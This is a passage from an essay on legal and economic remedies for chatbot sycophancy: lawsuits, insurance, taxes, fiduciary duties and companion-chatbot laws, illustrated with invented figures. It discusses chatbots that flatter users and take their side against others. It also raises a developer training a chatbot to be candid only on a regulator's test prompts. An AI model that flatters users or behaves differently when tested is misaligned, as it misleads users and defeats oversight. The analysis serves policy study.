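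Florida's unfairness claim comes closer to charging for the harm itself. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. This standard nearly defines an internality, since people can't avoid a harm they don't notice. It also requires a court to weigh harm against benefits, which an A/B test of user satisfaction doesn't do. However, only injury to the consumer counts, so the partner's loss would not.

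Public nuisance is the only claim in these suits meant to protect everybody. It means an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as health or safety. Traditional examples are blocked roads and foul smells, and more recently states have used the theory against makers of lead paint and opioids. Florida's claim expressly covers people "impacted or affected by the harms caused by ChatGPT" as well as its users. The state wants OpenAI to stop the harm and pay for the economic costs to Florida and its residents.

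| Claim | What leads to payment | Could it cover the man's partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Harm to a particular person | Only if she suffered a loss the law recognises and could prove its cause |
| Deception | Misleading statements to consumers | No, though she might benefit if the company changed its product |
| Unfairness | Substantial harm that consumers can't avoid | No, for the same reason |
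| Public nuisance | Harm to the community | In principle, as one of many |

Nuisance law would probably not help her in practice either. The Florida complaint lists self-harm, violence, eating disorders, addiction and cognitive decline, but not damaged relationships. To add them, the state would need evidence that agreeable answers prolong quarrels, which is still missing.

Courts also disagree about how far the theory extends. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to apply nuisance law to the sale of a legal product. More recently, four school districts sued social media companies for negligence and nuisance over children's mental health, and a California appeals court declined to revive their claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Like the partner, the districts were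 third parties bearing a cost of other people's use. An attorney general has a better chance because state law specifically allows the state to sue over public nuisances, but the ruling suggests that the costs users impose on others may not be easy to recover.

California's suit may test the theory further. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of developing models that could put the public at risk. This extends the claim to possible future harm as well as past harm, which is closer to what Weil wants punitive damages to cover.

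### The verdicts against social media companies

The state suits borrow heavily from earlier litigation against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Two juries ruled against the company in March 2026.

New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. State law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations. The jury did not have to add up the injuries of individual children. The state left its nuisance claim for a judge to decide separately, and used it to ask for changes such as effective age checks.

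A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said that their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. The claim was for negligence because Judge Kuhl had ruled out product liability, but Epstein Becker Green's lawyers conclude that a jury has now "applied product liability logic to algorithmic design". The jurors accepted that a company can be negligent in how it designs a product to hold attention.

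Meta's share of the award, 4.2 million dollars, is less than the company earns in an hour. The verdict matters mainly because thousands of similar suits were pending. A thousand awards of the same size would cost the two companies 6 billion dollars, enough to influence a design decision. Neither jury ordered Meta to change its apps, since only judges can do that.

In August, Meta settled with the states over teenagers' use of social media. Bernard and Hendrix call the settlement a landmark and suggest that it may have encouraged attorneys general to pursue other technology companies. Part of the settlement depends on Meta's rivals. Similar terms could suit chatbots too, since no developer wants to be the only candid one.

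### Where the comparison with social media fails

The comparison is strongest for features that keep people using a product. A chatbot that ends every answer with another question works much like a feed that never runs out, and in both cases the company can measure the extra use more easily than the harm. Internal research and staff warnings are also likely to be important in both.

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. This defence is weaker for chatbot companies. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it was only passing on someone else's words. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* discusses whether the law can protect a developer at all when a machine produces the words.

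The evidence is also better than it is for social media. A social media company may know which videos a teenager saw, but not what she thought of them. A chatbot's log contains both sides of the conversation, including what the user believed at the start and how the chatbot responded. For the man's quarrel, the log would show that the chatbot told him his partner had ignored his needs, but not what he would have done after a candid answer.

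Courts would find it harder to design a remedy for chatbots than for social media. A court can order a company to switch off autoplay or night-time notifications, and anyone can check whether it has done so. Autoplay can be removed without changing the video, but a chatbot's agreement with a user is part of its answer, and agreeing is often correct. A judge who ordered OpenAI to stop being sycophantic would need a definition of sycophancy, a test for it and a passing score, and researchers still disagree about the definition and the test. An order about content would also raise a harder free speech question than one about notifications.

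Most remedies for social media also concern children. If the man in the quarrel is 35, verifying his age would not stop the chatbot from telling him that he did nothing wrong.

### What companies have changed

Companies added several safeguards soon after families sued, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused the changes. Companies were also under pressure from government. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the following month.

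| Change | Timing | How far a lawsuit explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces new protections for minors | October 2024, the week Garcia sued | Probably in part, though work on them must have begun earlier |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025, a month after the Raines sued | Probably a good deal, since OpenAI announced a launch date within a week of the suit |
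| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | In part, though the company cited regulators' questions and news reports |
| OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | January 2026 | In part, since it announced the plan three weeks after the Raines sued |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | Unclear, since OpenAI's stated reasons were low use and better replacements |
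| OpenAI keeps the alleged stalker's account locked | April 2026 | Fully for the period of the order, because a judge required it |

Parental controls are the change most plausibly caused by the lawsuits. OpenAI had not offered them in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's launch, and a company that expects to face a jury has an obvious reason to show that it acted quickly. The suits may also have sped up the update that improved ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, which OpenAI released in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued.

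It is much harder to credit lawsuits with making ChatGPT less sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, promised new tests and released the less sycophantic GPT-5 before the Raines sued on 26 August. Garcia's case was already under way, but it concerned another company and a different kind of app. So far, the changes that followed lawsuits mainly protect children and people in crisis, whose families have the strongest claims.

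## Insurance, financial guarantees and taxes

The threat of damages can influence a developer only up to the amount it could pay. Steven Shavell described this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that could not pay the damages a court might award is *judgment-proof*, and it has too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. Insurance, deposits and taxes can help because they collect money before a court rules, and often before anyone is hurt.

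Suppose the company behind a small companion app has 30 million dollars in assets and a 5% chance each year of causing 200 million dollars of harm. A safeguard that costs 2 million dollars a year would halve that chance. It would prevent 5 million dollars of expected harm a year, so society would gain from it. But the company can't lose more than its assets, so the safeguard would save it only 2.5% of 30 million, or 750,000 dollars a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the company doesn't buy it.

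Under strict liability, the company would buy the safeguard only if it had more than 80 million dollars to lose. Under negligence, it would buy the safeguard if it had more than 40 million to lose, because a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing. Many small harms can create the same problem as a single disaster. An app that does 5 dollars of harm a year to each of 20 million users causes 100 million dollars of harm a year.

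### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, which Megan Garcia and other parents sued over harm to their children, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

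The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, according to the company's filings, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. Revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, according to figures collected in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026, the company was losing $8 to $9 million a month. A company losing money at that rate may not expect to exist when a jury reaches its verdict, so the threat of damages can stop deterring it well before its money runs out.

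In December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the app with a bid of over 32 million dollars, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims for 20 million. Character.AI announced both results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only 24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That cash and Disney's 20 million add up to less than the debts, even before subtracting the costs of the bankruptcy. A judge still has to approve the sales at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

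It is unclear what injured people will receive. Fortune (2026) reported that the January settlement with several families was only "in principle", and outsiders can't tell whether the families received their money before the bankruptcy. People with unpaid injury claims usually have to wait until the company has paid its secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy case. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the court would treat the lawsuits.

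Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale generally protects the buyer from the seller's debts, leaving injured people to claim against whatever the seller has left. Character.AI also argued that its 163 million users were not creditors and planned to inform them through blog posts and links in the app, according to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). People harmed by someone else's use of the app would be even less likely than users to see these notices.

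Money can also leave a company before its victims sue. In August 2024, two months before Garcia's suit, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and bought out its investors. The families could also sue Google, but future victims may have no second defendant. The owners of a limited liability company like Smirks and Pangs normally risk only what they invest in it. If the company owns little besides the app, it may be as judgment-proof as Character.AI was.

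### How a premium could change the design

An insurer that has to pay for the harm a developer causes will want to know how much to expect. It can charge more for a riskier chatbot, or make cover conditional on a sycophancy test before each release. It can also exclude harms it doesn't want to pay for.

In the running example, the candid chatbot causes $1 of harm per user per year and the agreeable one causes $5. Suppose an insurer covers all of the developer's liability and charges a premium equal to the expected claims plus 20% for its own costs.

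| Developer's result in dollars per user and year (invented) | Candid | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before insurance | 10 | 12 |
| Liable for all harm, premium matches the version | 8.80 | 6 |
| Liable for all harm, same premium of 3.60 for both | 6.40 | 8.40 |
| Liable for one harm in four, premium matches the version | 9.70 | 10.50 |

The developer picks the candid version if the insurer can measure the difference. If the insurer can't, and charges the same premium for both, the developer picks the agreeable one. The insurer then loses money and raises the premium to 6 dollars, but the developer still earns 2 dollars more from the agreeable version. Insurance has made things worse here, because full liability without it would have led the developer to choose the candid version.

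Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. Insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer. In this example, the developer would switch only if it bore more than half of the harm itself.

The last row illustrates an argument by Gabriel Weil and his co-author Arnold that insurance without liability does not internalise costs. Insurance can support liability but can't replace it, because an insurer has no reason to charge for harm that its customer will never have to pay for. If the man's partner never sues, her loss costs the insurer nothing, and even a perfectly calculated premium will leave it out.

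Insurers also need data. Car insurers can set prices from millions of past accidents, but lawsuits against chatbot companies are few, and developers replace their models every few months. An insurer would have to rely on tests instead. American fire insurers set a good precedent when they helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical equipment since the 1890s. But sycophancy is harder to test for than a fire hazard, because researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

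Other kinds of insurance give less reason for optimism. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy insurance that protects company directors against shareholder lawsuits. They concluded that these insurers did little to monitor their customers or improve their conduct.

### What insurers offer and exclude

Many insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities.

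An insurance exclusion can strengthen the incentive to prevent harm if the developer has plenty of money, because it must then cover the harm with its own money. When the developer only runs a small app, the exclusion may just leave victims uncompensated.

Specialist insurers cover some AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company that works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began covering losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

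These insurance products mainly suit businesses that worry about mistakes. A policy that pays when a chatbot gets worse would not pay if the chatbot flatters users no more than it did when the insurer assessed it. An insurer could add conditions about sycophancy, but it would gain little unless sycophancy led to claims.

The largest developers may do without much insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to 300 million dollars for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even 300 million dollars is only 25 cents for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, which would leave the company with the cost of claims and the incentive to prevent them.

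### Compulsory cover, deposits and funds

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance, because cover beyond its own assets mostly benefits its victims. The state can make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers and as Weil proposes for dangerous AI models. Shavell later found that compulsory insurance leads companies to take more care if insurers can observe that care and adjust the premium. If insurers can't, companies may take less care, because their own assets are no longer at risk.

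He considers requiring a minimum amount of assets instead. This gives the owners something to lose, but it also shuts out small companies whose products would have done more good than harm.

Similarly, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) suggest in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety issues within a set period. They compare this to bottle deposits, which led people in Michigan to return 95% of bottles within a year. The money would be available even if the AI company later went bankrupt.

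The refund would have to vary with the harm. If the developer deposited 5 dollars per user and got back whatever was left after paying for the measured harm, it would recover 4 dollars with the candid version and nothing with the agreeable one, which would be enough to make it choose the candid one. But if any safety issue cost it the whole deposit, a company with a billion users would almost certainly lose the deposit with either version, so it would go back to the agreeable one.

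Deposits also tie up money. At 5 dollars per user, an app with 20 million users would have to deposit 100 million dollars, about four times the cash that the winning bidder offered for Character.AI's app.

Developers could instead pay into a shared fund. American nuclear operators must each buy $500 million of insurance per site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. The pool can compensate victims when no single company could. For everyday harm, though, sharing the cost weakens each company's incentive to prevent it. If companies contributed according to their number of users, a company with 30% of the market would pay for only 30% of the harm it caused. In the running example, only a company with more than half the market would choose the candid chatbot.

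The US fund for vaccine injuries has a similar limitation. It compensates people without requiring proof of carelessness, using money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against. The tax is the same for safer and riskier vaccines, so the fund helps victims but does not reward safer manufacturers. A fund for people harmed by chatbots could likewise help families without making any chatbot more candid.

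### Choosing what to tax

A tax applies even if nobody sues. Under the Pigouvian rule, the rate should equal the harm that one more unit of the taxed activity does to others. In the earlier estimate, that would be $2 per undeserved agreement, or 4% of the $50 that a longer quarrel costs, but this figure includes harm to the user, which a strict Pigouvian tax would leave out.

The government would need only a count of undeserved agreements and their average effect. It would not have to find out which quarrels the chatbot had prolonged. But what it taxes, the *tax base*, largely determines what the developer does. Suppose people use the candid version of the chatbot for 20 hours a year and the agreeable one for 30.

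| Tax (invented figures) | Candid version leaves | Agreeable version leaves | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars per user | 5 | 7 | Agreeable |
| 20% of revenue | 8 | 9.60 | Agreeable |
| 25 cents per hour of use | 5 | 4.50 | Candid |
| 2 dollars per undeserved agreement | 9 | 7 | Candid |
| Only the harm above the candid version's | 10 | 8 | Candid |

The 5-dollar tax, like any flat charge, leaves the agreeable version 2 dollars ahead. It can still reduce harm by making the developer serve fewer people. OpenAI's ads bring in less than a dollar per user per year, so a 5-dollar tax might end the free service without making the paid one more candid. A revenue tax below 100% shrinks the gap between the versions but doesn't reverse it.

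The tax on time works in this example because flattery keeps people talking. But it charges the candid version 5 dollars for only 1 dollar of harm, and it would also apply to a student who spends an hour a day learning French. Taxing only the hours above a threshold would spare most ordinary users, though not that student.

Taxing tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, would be easier because companies already count them for billing. Bornstein and Bedi describe a proposed token tax as a way to discourage wasteful use. However, the tax could slightly favour flattery, because telling the man he was right takes fewer tokens than asking how his partner would describe the evening.

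Charging the developer only for harm beyond what the candid version causes changes its choice while adding the least to the cost of offering the candid version. Much as under a negligence rule, the developer doesn't pay for the dollar of harm that the candid version still causes. Someone would have to define the candid version used as the benchmark, and developers would lobby for a lenient definition.

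### Taxes for energy, jobs and attention

A tax can raise money, change behaviour or do some of both. The better a corrective tax works, the less it raises. The charge on extra harm, for example, would bring in nothing once the developer switched to the candid version. A government that wanted steady funding for AI oversight would do better with a broad tax on revenue, because a tax meant to raise money works best when companies carry on as before.

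Faivre and Cen see both uses for AI taxes and add a third, redistributing AI's gains and costs. They also point out a political advantage in the United States, where the Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. A charge on sycophancy might not qualify, because reconciliation rules exclude measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

The American proposals that Faivre and Cen describe mostly concern energy, jobs and the distribution of AI's profits:

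- Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax, based on company stock, to start a public wealth fund.
- Mark Kelly's plan would use contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures.
- Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax, with attention to data centres' use of energy.
- Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

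Energy taxes would hardly affect sycophancy. One proposal that Bornstein and Bedi discuss would charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and they put the electricity for one chatbot query at 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours. Someone who sends ten queries a day would add at most about 6 cents a year to the developer's tax bill. Even if flattery made people use the chatbot 50% more, the extra tax would be about 3 cents, compared with 2 dollars of extra earnings in the example.

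Taxes on attention come closer to aligning developers' incentives with social cost. Bornstein and Bedi cite recent research that proposes Pigouvian taxes on social media companies for capturing people's attention. In 2024, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a 50% US tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. If OpenAI's ads brought in $1 billion a year, roughly their rate at the end of August 2026, the tax would be $250 million a year, or about 20 cents per weekly user.

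Such a tax would weaken the incentive to prolong free conversations. It would not affect companion apps funded by subscriptions, and might even encourage companies to adopt that model. None of these proposals would tax sycophancy itself, but Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on data centres' water or energy use could fund a database of mental health incidents involving chatbots, which could at least help to measure severe harm.

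### Measuring the harm and avoiding the tax

A regulator could estimate the rate of undeserved agreement from a fairly small sample of conversations. If it checked 1,000 at random and found undeserved agreement in a quarter of them, the margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points, or 54 cents on a tax of 5 dollars per user. Judging which agreements were undeserved is much harder when the regulator, like the chatbot, has heard only one side of the quarrel.

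The tax rate could also be badly wrong, because the 4-point effect behind it is invented. If the true effect were 1 point, a 2-dollar tax would push the developer to the candid version even though the agreeable one would be better for society. Faivre and Cen warn that poor proxies can cause both undertaxation and overtaxation. A regulator could start with a low rate and raise it as evidence came in, but the low rate might change nothing if the developer had only two versions to choose from.

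Developers would also look for cheaper ways to lower the score. They could make a chatbot refuse to discuss relationships or contradict every user, so the tax would have to count undeserved criticism as well. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and a developer might similarly train a chatbot to be candid only on a regulator's standard prompts. Samples of real conversations would be harder to game, but they would expose people's private lives to inspectors.

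Audits could be too expensive for small companies. An annual audit costing 500,000 dollars would be trivial for a company with a billion users, but it would cost a company with 50,000 users 10 dollars per user, which is all that the candid version earns. Exempting small companies would solve this, but it could also exempt companion apps whose users are especially vulnerable, and companies might split up to stay below the limit. A cheap standard test that the regulator pays for would probably be better.

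Models with *open weights*, which anyone can download and run, are harder still to tax. The original developer may not know how many people use the model, may earn nothing from them, and can't change copies they have already downloaded. Someone else may also retrain a candid model to flatter its users. It would make more sense to tax the company that runs the finished chatbot for the public, based on where its users live, so that the company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its computers abroad. Someone who runs a model on their own laptop would still pay nothing, even if it often sided with them in arguments with their partner.

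## Duties of loyalty and laws on chatbot design

Setting damages or taxes for everyday advice requires knowing how many more quarrels drag on after an agreeable answer than after a candid one, which nobody has measured. Lawmakers do not need that number if they regulate the developer's conduct directly, either by imposing a *duty of loyalty*, which obliges the developer to put users' interests ahead of its own, or by passing laws on chatbot design.

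### When a developer owes loyalty

A trustee who manages someone's inheritance is a *fiduciary*, so she may not put the money into a venture from which she profits. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that the developer of an AI assistant can be a fiduciary too. The developer has discretion over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it steps in. Users are vulnerable to those decisions because they can't inspect the training or check whose interests it serves. They also come to rely on the developer as they confide in the assistant and adapt it to their needs.

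These features alone don't make someone a fiduciary, since employers have similar power over their staff. The developer must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest. Lange finds this undertaking in the product's design. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned invites people to trust it, and courts can hold a fiduciary to such an invitation even if the contract disclaims it.

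This step is the most contestable, because a good salesman is also attentive, and his customers know who pays him. The argument is strongest for companion apps and advisers. Lange would extend it to a general assistant that someone has used for months, but the duty may not cover someone who asks about one quarrel and never returns.

Once the relationship is fiduciary, the developer has four duties:

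| Duty | What the developer owes its users | What it could mean for the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Decisions that serve users' interests before its own | No training the chatbot to take the man's side so that he comes back |
| Care | Competent judgement, and an effort to discover harm that users can't see | Checking whether months of agreement leave people worse off |
| Candour | The facts users need to protect themselves, including news of major changes | Frank answers, as well as a warning that the chatbot tends to agree |
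| Good faith | Changes only for purposes that fit the relationship users signed up for | No making the chatbot argue with him just because the developer thinks it would do him good |

### From a poor measure to a disloyal one

Some feedback shows whether users benefit, such as a report that code doesn't run, and loyalty requires the developer to learn from it. Satisfaction ratings are a less reliable guide. For Lange, relying on them is at first a question of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It becomes disloyal when the developer knows how the ratings fail and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start, because the developer gains when they rise.

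OpenAI's April 2025 update could have been careless or disloyal. If nobody realised that the thumbs-up reward encouraged flattery, adding it was at worst careless. If the people who approved the update understood the testers' warning and went ahead to keep users coming back, they were disloyal. An outsider would need the company's internal messages to tell which it was.

A conflicted decision breaches the duty even if it harms nobody, just as the trustee does wrong even if her venture succeeds. This spares a court the hardest question in an ordinary lawsuit, which is whether the answer prolonged the quarrel. Courts can also make a fiduciary hand over the profit from a breach, and that is easier to calculate than the harm. In the running example, the agreeable chatbot earns 2 dollars more per user per year than the candid one. If a court takes those 2 dollars with probability $q$, the agreeable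 version leaves the developer with

$$12 - 2q$$

dollars, which beats the candid version's 10 unless the court catches every breach. As with damages, a court that misses some breaches would have to take more than the gain to change the developer's choice.

### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Fiduciary law requires a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it does not affect her judgement. If she can do neither, she must stop the conflicted activity.

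Lange proposes four ways to neutralise the conflict inside an AI company:

- separate the teams that answer for engagement from those that decide on training and evaluation
- have independent reviewers check training against users' interests
- record the reasons for decisions that affect users
- make identifiable people responsible for those decisions

Lange doubts that this would be enough at present. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a firm can change how it pays her without changing the advice. In a commercial chatbot, the engagement metric is closely tied to what the training optimises, and a separate safety team would receive a model already shaped by that training. Lange therefore makes the four measures conditional on engineers finding a way to separate the metric from the training objective. If they can't, he argues, the developer must stop letting retention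 or revenue metrics shape the chatbot. He also warns that companies might adopt the measures to look compliant while the conflict remains.

The duty of care also requires a developer to look for harm. A developer that could detect a slow decline across its users but doesn't look is at fault, regardless of what it would have found. It can't use the excuse that monitoring costs too much unless outsiders with access to its data and cost models have checked that claim. But monitoring requires the developer to observe users' conversations more closely, which gives it more power over them. Lange would allow a company to limit monitoring to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm.

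### Candour that users did not ask for

The duty of good faith could make sycophancy harder to fix. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because the developer believes this is better for people. The developer announces the change in advance and expects to lose engagement. Lange concludes that it still wrongs its existing users, because they did not authorise it to impose its own view of what is good for them.

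This is a serious objection to paternalism, and it partly supports the people who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. They had built habits around one chatbot and received another. But if users' attachment to flattery could block every correction, developers would have an incentive to flatter people early and later cite their expectations as a reason not to change. Lange would allow such changes, but he wants stronger justification for them and, where possible, settings that leave the choice to the user. He also permits changes made to obey the law or protect minors and third parties. The man's partner is a third party, so a developer could make its chatbot fairer to her without breaching good faith, as long as protecting her was its real reason.

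### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The idea comes from privacy law. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies resemble doctors and lawyers, who learn their clients' secrets and may not use them against the clients. American courts tolerate limits on what a lawyer may do with a client's information that they would reject as limits on what strangers may do with it, so a fiduciary duty might survive a constitutional challenge where an ordinary privacy law would fail. The Data Care Act, a 2018 Senate bill based on the idea, did not pass.

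Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of a typical American corporation already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a platform earns more when people stay longer, its directors can't put both shareholders and users first. A doctor may be tempted to order an unnecessary test, but her practice doesn't depend on such tests the way a platform depends on holding users' attention. Khan and Pozen concluded that a duty to users that was strong enough to matter would outlaw the platforms' business model, and that a weaker one would only give them the flattering title of fiduciary. They also feared that the proposal would distract lawmakers from stronger remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies.

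Balkin answered that duties to shareholders have never entitled a company to break the law. Directors must obey pollution rules even when polluting is profitable, and a statute could likewise require them to protect users' interests. This resolves the legal conflict but not the financial one, since directors still gain from every breach that nobody discovers. Lange responds by limiting the claim to assistants that people use over long periods and by offering the duties as a complement to regulation. He also insists that a company must stop what it can't neutralise, which concedes part of Khan and Pozen's point, because for some companies that activity may be their core business.

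### Loyalty to one side of a quarrel

A divorce lawyer owes loyalty to her client, not to the client's spouse. If a chatbot's developer owed the man the same loyalty, it would have to consider whether easy sympathy serves him. Easy sympathy often wouldn't, because he may lose a relationship he wants to keep. The developer's duty would then also benefit his partner, but only because their interests coincide.

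A user's interests and society's may not coincide. If a user gets another person to give in to him and is content with the result for years, a loyal adviser has served him well, even if she is worse off. A duty of loyalty can therefore address internalities, the harms users do to themselves, but does little about external costs. It could even increase them if developers made their chatbots better advocates for users.

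Professions limit loyalty to clients by adding duties to outsiders. Lawyers may not help a client commit fraud, and since a California ruling in 1976, therapists in many states have had to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. These exceptions cover only grave harm. No profession has a rule against making a client slower to apologise, for example.

### What the first companion laws require

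Design laws can protect people who are not users, but so far most of them protect children and people in crisis.

| Law | Enforcement and penalty | In force on 5 December 2026? | Does it reach ratings or engagement targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law of 2025 | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Yes, since November 2025 | No |
| California's SB 243 | Injured people, who can claim at least $1,000 per violation | Yes, since January 2026 | No |
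| New York's ban on unsafe features for minors | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Only where engagement overrides safety guardrails |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Public authorities, up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover | Yes, since February 2025 | Only if the result is harmful manipulation |

New York's 2025 law applies to systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Operators must have a safety protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that operators must also tell users they are talking to an AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours in long sessions, and that any fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

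SB 243 also requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might think it human. Operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break after every three hours of continuous use, according to the law firm ZwillGen. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. How far the law covers general chatbots is unclear and may depend on what counts as a "sustained" relationship, a difficulty raised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

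The California law lets any "person who suffers injury in fact" sue, which could include the man's partner. But the injury must result from a violation of the law, which does not forbid bad advice. She would have to argue that he would have made up with her if the app had reminded him that it was not human.

The original version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. A later draft would have required independent audits with public summaries. Legislators removed both provisions, which were the parts of the bill most closely tied to developers' incentives.

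### Whether warnings work

Users often miss warnings given at sign-up. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms demanded their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause. Even a user who reads that a chatbot tends to agree with people may forget it or, as Lange points out, assume that the current conversation is an exception. He concludes that disclosure can't discharge the duty of candour here and that the answers themselves have to be candid.

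Reminders that a chatbot is an AI are meant to keep users from mistaking it for a person, but Cheng and colleagues found that they don't make its agreement less persuasive. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have warned that such reminders may even hurt isolated people, who already know they are talking to a machine and may feel lonelier when reminded.

Gambling research offers some support for break reminders. Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive spins on an online slot machine. Sessions ended at that point about nine times as often as before, but the message stopped only around 1% of them or fewer. A three-hour reminder might have a similar effect on someone who talks to a chatbot all night, but it would never appear in a ten-minute conversation about a quarrel.

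### New York bans flattery for minors

In October 2026, New York became the first state to prohibit sycophancy toward minors outright. Its statute, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, including output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy with the user" and output that optimises engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. The statute gives a start date of 1 January 2027, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes a news report that gave 1 June.

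Adults may also benefit, because an operator can offer these features only to users it has verified are adults. The law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, except those restricted to purposes such as customer service or technical help. If the man lives in New York and hasn't proved his age, his chatbot isn't allowed to flatter him either. But he can get the flattery back by proving that he is 35, and a developer that profits when its chatbot agrees with users has a reason to make that quick and easy.

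The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the bill as introduced, would have banned only output that put flattery above the user's safety. Injured people could have sued for punitive damages, and if a user harmed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the harm. The final law bans sycophancy more broadly, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

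The maximum fine is large compared with the harm in the running example, where an undeserved agreement costs 2 dollars on average. If the attorney general collected 25,000 dollars for one in every 12,500 such answers, the developer would pay an average of 2 dollars per answer, equal to the average harm. But the offence is providing unsafe features to a user, so a court might count one violation per user. In that case, a tenth flattering answer to the same teenager would not increase the fine.

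The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. If a court treated the ratings that minors gave to banned flattery as such data, a developer could have to destroy a reward model trained on them. This provision may affect training most directly, though nobody has tested it yet.

### What counts as sycophancy?

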